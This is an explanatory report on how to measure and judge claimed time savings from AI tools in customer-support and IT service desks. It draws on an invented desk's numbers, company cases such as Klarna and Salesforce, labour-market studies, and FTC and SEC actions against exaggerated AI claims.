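People may work harder for a few weeks because a tool is new or a manager is watching, so the early saving may fade. Plotting the saving against weeks since each person got the tool can reveal this. A plot by calendar month can hide it, because new users keep arriving. The best evidence is against a quick fade, since the gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured in customer support held steady until their data ended at about five months.

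Total savings can also fall because staff use the tool less, even though it may still save as much on each ticket where they open it. In the Danish workplaces where 93 percent of workers had tried a chatbot, only 28 percent used one daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than two thirds of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in four countries used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025), a review of that year's surveys, concludes that employees readily use tools their company has bought, but that pilots built in-house fail to attract users.

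A licence count won't show how use varies between people or over time, so the desk needs to know the share of eligible tickets on which each person used the tool each month. An average of 70 percent could mean that everyone uses it on most tickets, or that half the desk uses it on 95 percent and the other half on 45. In the second case, talking to the reluctant half would probably achieve more than improving the tool.

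### Work that moves out of sight

When a chatbot takes the easy requests, the tickets left for people are harder on average, and other tools may save less time. If the desk adds a chatbot that properly resolves 3,000 five-minute tickets a month, all of them eligible for drafts, the drafting tool has 250 fewer hours of work to speed up, and its monthly saving falls from 189 hours to 163. Adding the results of two separate pilots would miss this reduction. To tell whether tickets have become harder or people have become slower, the desk can calculate the average time for each category and weight the averages by the mix of tickets in the pilot month.

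Rework may also fall on a different team. If 2 percent of the desk's tickets now reach the engineers with a wrong diagnosis attached, and each adds 20 minutes of work, the engineers lose 80 hours a month. The company's net saving is then 69 hours, while the desk still reports 149. Someone could find the problem by comparing the engineers' hours and escalations with the desk's figures. The best evidence that this happens is again Danish. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4 percent of people who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots. Among teachers it was 10 percent, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. For chatbot users, checking quality and compliance made up 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks.

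People mostly spend the time they save on other work. In the same survey, which allowed several answers, 85 percent of users moved the time they saved to other tasks, about 30 percent spent more time on the task the tool had shortened, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Some of this work is surely valuable, but a company that didn't plan for it won't have measured it. Its records will show fewer hours spent on tickets and no increase in anything else. A manager who decides beforehand to use the freed hours to fix recurring faults can measure the result by counting those faults.

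The quality of the tool's answers can also change after the pilot. The answers depend on documents that go out of date as systems change. If 2 percent of the pages go out of date each month and nobody corrects them, more than 21 percent are out of date after a year. The vendor may also replace the underlying model, which can improve most drafts but make a few worse. To detect these changes, a desk can run 100 old tickets through the tool every month and after every change of model, and compare the results with answers that an expert has approved. There is little evidence on how quickly these changes reduce savings. It consists mostly of practitioners' warnings, such as Clark's about documents that nobody updates when a process changes.

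### Reasons a saving can grow

A pilot can also understate what a tool will save. The outage data from the software company suggest that support workers learn from using the tool, and a month-long pilot ends before much of that learning happens. Models improve too, and a support desk that renews its subscription usually gets the better model without running another project.

Redesigning the work probably matters more than either, although it is harder to measure. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 19 percent of Danish workers whose employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found that fitting chatbots into existing work was the most common new task, making up about 26 percent of new tasks, with the highest shares in IT support and software development. That work takes time now and may bring gains later. In *Artificial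 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that productivity growth may rise as workers and firms learn to use the tools better.

Suppose that better documents and a newer model at the invented desk raise the eligible share to 80 percent, use to 90 percent and the saving per ticket to 20 percent. The tool then saves 14.4 percent, or 432 hours a month, which falls to 392 after upkeep. That is more than twice the first result from routine use but still below the 450 hours in the pilot report. Some of the improvement may come from requesters reading the rewritten documents rather than from the tool.

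According to *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*, developers often build simpler AI agents to make them reliable enough for routine use. A simpler agent makes fewer mistakes but handles fewer tickets, so evaluators have to measure the saving per ticket together with the share of tickets that are eligible.

### Klarna: the work of 700 people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service employees and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. The news led to a slump in the share price of the world's largest call-centre operator, according to Heise's *After AI offensive*. That December, Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's headcount had fallen 22 percent to 3,500, mostly because the company had not replaced people who left.

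In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again because its approach had led to "lower quality". Fortune (2025) presented this as a reversal, while Finextra reports that Klarna said it was "evolving" the strategy. Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to be able to reach a person, and described a trial of remote workers who log in for shifts much as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Klarna hoped this group would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced support workers, so the new hiring doesn't prove that Klarna's AI assistant had stopped saving work.

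It is hard to tell what Klarna's figure of 700 meant. A company can get such a number by dividing the chatbot's conversations by the number a person handles. At the invented desk, where each support worker handles 444 tickets a month, a chatbot that ends 3,000 requests a month would count as nearly seven people. That chatbot saved only 80 hours, or about half a full-time job, because half of its requests went unsolved and the rest were easy. Klarna may have calculated its figure more carefully. The fall in its headcount can't confirm the claim, because it covered the whole company and contractors did much of the support work. A smaller bill from those contractors would be better evidence.

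Klarna's overall results also don't show whether it saved money on customer support. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that revenue rose 12 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and that the adjusted operating result turned positive, and credits higher payment volume and slower growth in transaction costs. A real saving in customer support could be too small to notice in those figures.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs

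Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. ITPro reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank also said that automating simple enquiries left staff free for complicated ones that need "empathy and experience". In August it reversed the cuts and confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been wrong.

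The Finance Sector Union called the claimed fall in calls "an outright lie". TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* quotes the union as saying that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that the initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank let the 45 people keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

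Both sides could be right. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would take 1,000 more calls a week than before, but 2,000 fewer than without the bot. The bot would have saved staff time, but the bank would have had no spare staff.

Even if calls did fall by the reported 2,000 a week, that explains only a small part of the bank's cut of 45 jobs. At 140 available hours each per month, 45 people supply 6,300 hours. Two thousand calls a week is about 8,700 a month, so the calls would account for all 45 jobs only if each took 44 minutes. At six minutes each, which seems more likely for simple enquiries, they amount to about six jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45.

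### Salesforce: 9,000 to about 5,000

Salesforce, a business software company, sells Agentforce, a system for building AI agents, and uses it in its own customer support. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that AI agents and people had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers over the same period, with about the same satisfaction scores.

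The AI agents' half of the conversations would account for the 44 percent cut in staff only if those conversations were as long and as difficult as the others. That is unlikely, because the simplest questions are the easiest to automate. Similar satisfaction scores don't show that the AI agents and the staff did equally good work, because the scores came from customers with different problems.

Salesforce later described a less drastic change than 4,000 dismissals. In the following year, it moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business and did not fill other roles when people left. The company said hiring managers were often delighted with the engineers, but only the unfilled posts are a cashable saving for the company as a whole.

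Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *AI's next act*, put Salesforce's annualised saving at $100 million. That is $25,000 for each of the 4,000 posts, about a third of what a post costs at the invented desk. Many of the posts may have been in low-wage countries, or the $100 million may leave out people who changed jobs or be net of the tool's cost. In any case, multiplying 4,000 by an American salary would overstate the saving.

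Critics have focused on Salesforce's change of message. ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage* notes that a year earlier Benioff had said AI would augment workers, not replace them. Salesforce also has an obvious interest in reporting a large number, because its support desk is the best advertisement for Agentforce. CX Today's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* reports that over 12,500 companies were building on Agentforce at the time of the cuts. Still, of the three companies, Salesforce has the strongest case that a large saving lasted, since it was still leaving support posts empty a year later.

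### What happened to pay, hours and jobs

Company stories are a small and unrepresentative sample, because a firm whose tool saved 3 percent has little reason to publicize it. Humlum and Vestergaard studied a much larger group by linking their survey to Danish payroll records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. They compared changes in earnings and recorded hours between chatbot users and similar people who didn't use chatbots. The difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent. The study also found no effect among daily users, among people who reported large gains, or in any of the 11 occupations studied.

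The Danish result is good evidence against cashable savings on any scale by 2024, but it provides little evidence about capacity savings, which don't show up in recorded hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, that users saved 3 percent of their time on average. At the invented desk, that is 90 hours a month, less than one post. These findings also predate most AI agents that work by themselves.

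The study found that employment of early-career workers had fallen in the Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it had in the United States. But the trend was no different in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that did not. A company that adopted a tool and then hired fewer graduates could easily credit the tool with a smaller payroll that it may not have caused.

Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, summarises a newer version of the paper in which 78 percent of firms use AI and executives estimate that it has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that 2 percent of businesses in the US Census Bureau's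 survey reported a fall in employment because of AI, while 2.3 percent reported a rise. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions.

These survey averages are evidence against applying a service desk's percentage saving to the whole company, but they can't refute a claim about the desk itself. If support makes up 5 percent of a firm's staff and a tool saves 15 percent of their time, the firm saves 0.75 percent of its labour, and an executive could fairly answer "no effect".

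There is also reason for caution about what managers say in public. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies on investor calls increasingly credit AI for productivity gains that aggregate data don't clearly show. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity.

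### Abandoned projects

Casoria and colleagues cite an S&P Global survey in which 42 percent of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17 percent in 2024. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its trial projects before they reached routine use. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, found that the share of AI uses in full production had doubled to 31 percent over the same period. Both findings can be true if companies are starting many more projects than before. Consultancies also measure production use differently. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* reports that 25 percent of companies have moved at least 40 percent of their experiments into production, which can't be compared with the S&P Global or ISG figures.

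Pilots are meant to screen out tools that don't save enough, so a high rate of abandonment isn't bad in itself, but it inflates the results of the projects that survive. Suppose a company runs ten pilots, each of which truly saves 5 percent, and measures each with a standard error of 4 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will appear to save about 11 percent. If the company scales it up, the saving will seem to halve in routine use even though the tool hasn't changed. Measuring the chosen pilot again on new tickets, before anyone announces the number, removes this error.

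### Where the 95 percent comes from

The most quoted figure about failed AI projects, that 95 percent of pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) at MIT's NANDA project. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and collected survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

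The claim changed as people repeated it. The report stated that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5 percent of pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue acceleration, and its sample sizes, 150 interviews and 350 employees, differed from the report's. Casoria and colleagues wrote that 95 percent of implementations fail. These claims count different things (organisations, pilots and implementations), and a pilot can save a service desk hundreds of hours without accelerating revenue.

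In the MIT report, 60 percent of organisations had looked at AI tools built for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put a tool into successful use. The success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was therefore 25 percent. Similarly, one AI project in four delivered its promised return in an IBM survey that Fortune cited in its Klarna story. BigDATAwire notes that, in the MIT report, about 67 percent of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with 33 percent of internal projects.

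The sample is also small. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent, and this sample was not random, because it came from people who attend AI conferences or agree to interviews. A critical post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* objects that the lead author works at Microsoft and that the extent of MIT faculty involvement is unclear. BigDATAwire raises the project's ties to companies developing ways for AI agents to communicate. These interests matter, but less than the number and selection of organisations behind the 5 percent figure.

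BigDATAwire's most useful criticism for a service desk is that the report counted a pilot as a failure if it brought no sustained gain in profit, even if it did some good. By that test, the invented desk, which saved 149 hours a month without anyone leaving, would be among the 95 percent counted as failures. The figure is evidence that in early 2025 few of the companies in one small study could point to profit from task-specific AI tools. It doesn't show how likely a particular pilot is to save time, and it describes tools that are more than a year old.

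### Keeping the figure current

A company that publishes a saving or budgets on it needs to keep measuring it, because the pilot's conditions will not last. The way that takes the least staff time is to keep a small, lasting holdout group of tickets handled without the tool, which the desk should draw only from eligible tickets. Across all 12,000 tickets a month, the saving averages about 0.9 minutes per ticket, slightly less than a 10 percent holdout can reliably detect in a quarter. Across the 7,200 eligible tickets, it averages 1.6 minutes, and a 10 percent holdout can detect a saving of about 1.3 minutes in a quarter. Holding out a tenth of the eligible tickets means giving up about 19 hours of savings a month.

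Each quarter, the desk should re-estimate every input separately instead of updating only the total. In this hypothetical year, people lose interest in the second quarter, outdated documents spoil some drafts in the third, and the desk rewrites the documents and retrains everyone before the fourth.

| Quarter | Eligible tickets | Used on | Saving per ticket | Hours saved per month | Upkeep | Net hours per month |
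|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 15% | 189 | 40 | 149 |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 15% | 149 | 40 | 109 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 12% | 119 | 40 | 79 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 18% | 304 | 60 | 244 |

The year's total is 1,743 hours, about a third of the 5,400 projected from the pilot. A manager who saw only the net hours would have known in September that the saving had nearly halved, but not whether to talk to the staff or repair the documents. With the separate inputs, the manager could have acted on the fall in use in June.

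One named person should be responsible for the figure. That person keeps its definition, the data and the date of the last estimate, and has the authority to withdraw it when the model, the ticket mix or the team changes. Neither the vendor nor the manager whose budget depends on the tool should have this role. At the invented desk, the work might take two days a quarter, mostly spent finding out what else changed.

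## Judging a claimed saving

Most people who act on a savings figure did not help produce it. A head of IT reading a vendor's brochure, or a finance director looking at a slide from the service desk, cannot repeat the measurement. Such readers can still find out what evidence the figure is based on and judge whether it is enough for the decision they have to make.

### A scale of evidence

| Level | What the claim includes | Example | Decision it can support |
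|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unexplained total | Hours or a percentage, with no working | Microsoft's 20,000 engineering hours | Asking for the working, or starting a free trial |
| 2. Stated assumptions | Number of uses, share that helped, minutes saved per use | Wix's 675 hours a month | A pilot, or a subscription the company can cancel at any time |
| 3. Logged time and a baseline | Measured times before and after | Meta's figures for its DrP platform | Keeping or dropping a cheap tool |
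| 4. Credible comparison group | Similar work done without the tool in the same period | The call centre whose trainers got automatic call analysis | A one-year contract, or a wider rollout |
| 5. Randomised or staggered rollout | A comparison group set by chance or by rollout date, with quality and cost reported | The customer-support rollout studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for time and quality | Cutting posts, signing a long contract or publishing the figure |
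| 6. Later re-measurement | All of level 5, plus a new estimate after months of routine use | A lasting holdout group | Renewing the contract, or keeping staffing low in next year's budget |

Parts of a claim can belong at different levels of evidence. The invented desk may have strong evidence that it saved 450 hours but very little that it saved $20,250, and a director who wants to cut posts should rely on the evidence for the money.

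The type of study alone doesn't determine the level of evidence either. METR assigned tasks at random in its second trial of programmers but distrusted the result because developers had held tasks back. Logs that show a large, sudden drop after a steady year are more convincing than a randomised trial that splits 27 people into two groups.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Logs and a sensitivity check are enough for a cheap tool that the desk can cancel. The invented desk's drafting tool costs $2,505 a month in licences and usage charges, which is the value of 56 staff hours, and upkeep of the documents takes another 40 hours. In routine use, support workers use a draft on 5,040 tickets a month, so the tool breaks even if it saves 68 seconds on each of them. The estimated saving from the pilot was 2.25 minutes. That estimate would have to be about twice the true saving before the desk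 lost by subscribing, assuming the desk has a use for the hours. If the manager is wrong, she can cancel after losing a month's fee.

Cutting posts is harder to undo. Based on the pilot, the desk appeared to need only 23 people, but in routine use it needs 26. A desk that had let four people go would have to recruit three replacements, who might need months to reach full speed. Commonwealth Bank had to reverse its job cuts publicly. A company planning to cut jobs or sign a three-year contract should first have a comparison group.

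The opposing argument is that waiting for good evidence also costs money. If the drafting tool saves a net 149 hours a month, a six-month study before launch gives up 894 hours, worth about $40,000. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then, so the study would describe a tool that nobody uses any more. The UK government's revised evaluation guidance is partly in line with this view. It puts more weight on learning how to improve while a programme is running, according to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).

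Lost savings are a good argument against studies that delay a launch, but a much weaker one against a trial that randomises tickets, because half the tickets get the tool from the first day. Over four weeks, the desk would give up about 95 hours, worth about $4,250, and would know at the end whether the saving was real. Very small teams have a better reason not to run a trial, since they may never collect enough tickets.

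Even a team that skips the trial should record task times for a month before switching the tool on, because nobody can collect a baseline afterwards. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* asks evaluators to document exactly how the work was done before the AI was introduced. It says evaluation should be in proportion to the project, but that many AI projects need more of it than ordinary projects of the same size because they are untested.

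### Seven questions for any claim

1. What is the unit, and what period does it cover? Minutes per ticket, hours per month and a running total can't be compared until somebody converts them. A running total with no start date also tends to look better every time the company publishes it, even if people are using the tool less.

2. Who was counted? A saving "among active users" leaves out everyone who tried the tool and gave up. The answer should give the number of people or tickets at the start and the number in the final calculation.

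3. Compared with what? "Manual work" is only half an answer. Somebody also has to say how long the manual work took, who measured it and when.

4. Whose time? A chatbot can save a support worker five minutes and cost the customer twenty. Some of the work may also have moved to engineers, to a contractor or to the vendor's own staff.

5. What happened to quality? The answer should cover the same tickets and the same weeks as the time saving.

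6. What did it cost, including setup, upkeep of documents and checking?

7. Who paid for the study, and who chose the data? A financial interest doesn't make a figure wrong. Microsoft's own researchers published the standard error of their 30 percent cut in security incident times, which is how outsiders can see that the true effect might be close to zero.

A buyer who can ask only one question should ask what the figure is compared with. If the seller can't answer, the claim stays near the bottom of the scale, however large the claimed saving is.

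### Claims made to customers

In the United States, a vendor that can't answer such questions may also be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has long held that advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Fleischaker (2026) explains in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the same standard applies when the buyer is a business, and that the FTC can pursue a supplier who gives resellers deceptive marketing material.

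The case closest to customer support is Air AI, which sold software for holding phone conversations. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's promise that the software could do a full-time worker's entire job with no training or management. One of the company's slides put the cost of replacing a sales representative at $115,000. The FTC alleged that the software often couldn't place calls to businesses, schedule appointments or take down an email address, and that customers had to write out an answer to every possible question in advance. One customer spent months creating a test version for a construction company, and the software made up answers and read aloud parts of its script that were not meant to be spoken.

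According to the FTC, customers lost roughly $19 million. The settlement it announced in March 2026 includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators have to pay only $50,000 because they can't afford more. That is about a quarter of a cent for each dollar lost, so the enforcement came too late to help buyers much. The settlement also bans the operators from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

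ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners for places such as schools, advertised a 70 percent cut in staffing costs. It also reports that the scanners often flagged harmless items. Each false alarm takes up a guard's time, so these errors added to the guards' work. Under the settlement, the FTC barred Evolv from misrepresenting labour costs, including in comparisons. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*.

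Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC now is. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases of "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI, between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in a single year, so the two firms must define the term differently. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* argues that the FTC has largely stopped pursuing AI companies over what their products can do, and notes that it took the rare step of cancelling its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

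The two views can be reconciled, because the Rytr case was about reviews that the tool could generate, while the recent cases are about what sellers told their customers. The FTC (2026) was still finalising orders over such claims in August, when it required Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over a marketing service they had described as AI-powered.

These cases mostly involve products that barely worked or didn't do what the seller described. They offer little protection against a vendor that promises a 30 percent saving from a tool that saves 5 percent. Fleischaker reports that the National Advertising Division, the industry's own advertising watchdog, has gone further and objected to productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measured data. Its decisions don't have the force of law, but by that standard a figure from a satisfaction survey shouldn't appear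 in an advertisement.

### Claims made to investors

Securities law also applies when a listed company mentions its savings in a filing or on an investor call. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the software eliminated human order-taking, but the SEC found that people abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders.

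According to Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025), the first version of Presto's own software needed a person for every order, and a more advanced pilot version needed one to enter about 70 percent of them. Yet Presto had reported "non-intervention" rates of 95 percent. Both figures could be true if only the restaurant's staff counted as intervening. A restaurant owner might not care about this difference, but an investor would, because Presto was paying the people abroad who entered the orders.

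A team's internal estimate can end up in an advertisement or a filing once the marketing department finds it, often without the assumptions that came with it. Fleischaker advises companies to keep the test records from the time they make a claim, and a completed report on the saving would supply much of that record.

### Standards for the UK public sector

The UK government's standards are more useful to a service desk because they cover honest estimates as well as false ones. Under its guidance on AI projects, evaluators first look for a feasible randomised design and turn to other methods only if they find none. In one suggested design, which works even when all staff already have the tool, a randomly chosen half get extra training and encouragement to use it.

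Suppose encouraged support workers use a tool on 70 percent of tickets and the others on 40 percent, and the encouraged group takes 0.6 minutes less per ticket on average. Dividing 0.6 by the 30-point gap in use gives an average saving of two minutes on each ticket where the encouragement led someone to use the tool. This assumes that the encouragement, including any training, didn't speed people up in any other way. The method also needs a large workforce, since 27 people are far too few to detect a difference of 0.6 minutes.

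The UK government's *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025) lists avoided expenditure among the improvements that don't deliver cashable savings. A department in the invented desk's position therefore couldn't call the $18,900 a month from three avoided hires cashable.

Mixing cashable and capacity savings makes totals hard to compare. The Cabinet Office reported £3.4 billion of savings for 2020–21, all of it cashable, but the government's figures for 2022–23 include both kinds.

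The audit is the step most worth copying. The National Audit Office's *Cabinet Office functional savings* (2023) describes how the government's internal auditors checked the method behind each group of savings. The Cabinet Office could publish a group only if the auditors rated it "moderate" or better, meaning they had reasonable confidence in it. In *Efficiency reporting* (2025), officials asked the government's Financial Reporting Advisory Board (FRAB) to agree that departments should include efficiencies in their annual reports from 2026–27, or explain why they haven't. In a private company, a colleague from finance could check a service desk's method in a day or so.

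### Studies that vendors pay for

Many vendors commission a return-on-investment study from a research firm. Forrester's Total Economic Impact series is the best-known example. The usual method goes roughly like this:

1. The vendor pays the firm and supplies the names of customers who are willing to talk.
2. Analysts interview a handful of them, and sometimes add a survey.
3. The analysts combine the answers into a "composite organisation", an imaginary company with, say, 300 support workers.
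4. They estimate its costs and benefits over three years and reduce the benefits by a percentage to allow for uncertainty.
5. They publish the return on investment and the time the composite would take to recover its costs.

The vendor normally sees a draft, but the research firm has the final say. The report often includes enough of the arithmetic for readers to check it, which most press releases do not.

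The worst problem arises when the vendor chooses which customers the analysts interview. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers. Ten of them cut handling time by 20 percent, forty cut it by 5 percent and fifty saw no change, so the average cut is 4 percent. If the analysts interview five of the best ten, they hear of a 20 percent cut. Reducing that figure by 15 percent for uncertainty leaves 17 percent, still more than four times the average. The reduction allows for errors in what the five customers said, but not for the omission of the 90 customers who saved less.

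Interviewees also tend to give the "before" figure from memory, and these studies seldom have a comparison group, so most belong at the second level of the scale. Some sensibly count only part of each saved hour as money, but the share they count is also an assumption.

Such a study is still a decent checklist of costs, because customers who have installed the product remember costs that the brochure omitted. A buyer can keep the study's structure, replace the composite customer's numbers with their own, and ask the vendor how many customers it has and how many it named for the study. If the vendor won't say, the buyer should treat the published return as what a happy customer got.

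### InEight's 80 percent

Microsoft made a typical claim in August 2026, when it announced a free trial of Azure SRE Agent. It wrote that InEight, which makes construction software, was reporting an 80 percent cut in the time it takes to investigate incidents. InEight reported the same cut for triage of build failures, which happen when new code won't assemble into a working program.

| Question | Stated | Missing |
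|---|---|---|
| Unit and period | A percentage cut in investigation time and in build-failure triage | Minutes before and after, and the months covered |
| Who was counted | InEight | Number of incidents and teams, and whether incidents without the tool count |
| Compared with what | Nothing | A baseline or a comparison group |
| Whose time | Nothing | Whether engineers worked less or incidents just moved faster |
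| Quality | Nothing | How often the tool named the wrong cause |
| Cost | Nothing for InEight, though Microsoft publishes its list prices | InEight's bill and its setup time |
| Who produced it | InEight reported it and Microsoft, the seller, published it | Who measured it, and how Microsoft chose its examples |

This total is unexplained. InEight may have good data, and a cut of this size is believable for a task that is mostly searching logs. However, identical round numbers for two different tasks look more like estimates than measurements.

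Even if the figure is exact, its value depends on how much of each incident is spent investigating. Suppose a team has 30 incidents a month, and each takes an engineer an hour, including 20 minutes of investigation. An 80 percent cut in investigation time saves 16 minutes per incident, or 27 percent of the hour, which comes to eight hours a month. At Microsoft's list prices, with the more expensive model, 30 investigations and the availability charge cost $398, or about $50 per hour saved. If investigation takes 50 of the 60 minutes, the same 80 percent cut saves 20 hours a month, at about $20 per hour saved.

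A claim this large is also easy to test, because detecting a big effect takes few incidents. If investigation times vary as widely as the incident durations in Benninghoff's simulation, about a dozen incidents with the tool and a dozen without would usually be enough to detect an 80 percent cut. The team could randomly hide the agent's findings for some low-severity incidents, as Meta could with Diviner, and have engineers log the time they spend investigating. If the times in the two groups were about the same, an 80 percent cut would be very unlikely, though a 30 percent cut would still be possible.

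Microsoft suggests that new customers start with one service and one measurable problem, ideally a familiar incident, since they already know what a good answer looks like. That is sound advice for a first look, but it has the team test the agent where the documentation is probably best and its own engineers are quickest, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar failures at night. A team with 100 incidents a year would take about three months to collect 24 incidents, and the two months after the free trial would cost about $584 in availability charges, plus usage.

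### A one-page report

The right-hand column of the one-page template below shows how the invented desk could fill it in after the four-week trial of its drafting tool. The results are also invented.

| Field | What to write | The invented desk's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence with unit, period and range | In June, drafts cut active time by 1.5 minutes per ticket (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2) |
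| Tool | Name, model and any changes during the period | Drafting tool, same model throughout |
| Coverage | People and tickets, and anything left out | 27 support workers, all 12,000 tickets |
| Measure | Active or elapsed time, and how it was recorded | Active time from system logs, including follow-up work within seven days, capped at four hours |
| Comparison | What the tickets with the tool are compared with | A random half of tickets, without drafts |
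| Gross saving | Hours per month, with a range | 300 (160 to 440) if every ticket gets drafts |
| Quality | The same tickets and weeks as the saving | Reopened tickets: 5.4% with drafts, 5.0% without. Blind audit of 300 answers from each group: 3 errors with drafts, 2 without |
| Cost in money | Licences, usage, setup and errors | $5,205 a month |
| Cost in staff time | Upkeep, checking and evaluation | 155 hours a month: 100 on documents, 25 on audits, 30 given up for a 10% holdout group |
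| Net saving | Gross saving minus staff time | 145 hours a month |
| Type of saving | Capacity or cashable | Capacity. Payroll is unchanged and total spending is up by $5,205 a month |
| Use of the hours | What people do with them | Repairing the faults behind the most common tickets |
| Weakest assumption | The input most likely to be wrong | The 100 hours on documents, which come from a published ratio and not from timesheets |
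| Evidence level | One for each main figure | Gross saving: 5. Net saving: 2, because of the documents |
| Interests | Who measured, who paid and who checked | The desk's analyst measured, finance checked, and the vendor had no part |
| Next measurement | Date, method and the person who can withdraw the figure | September, from the holdout group, by the desk's analyst |
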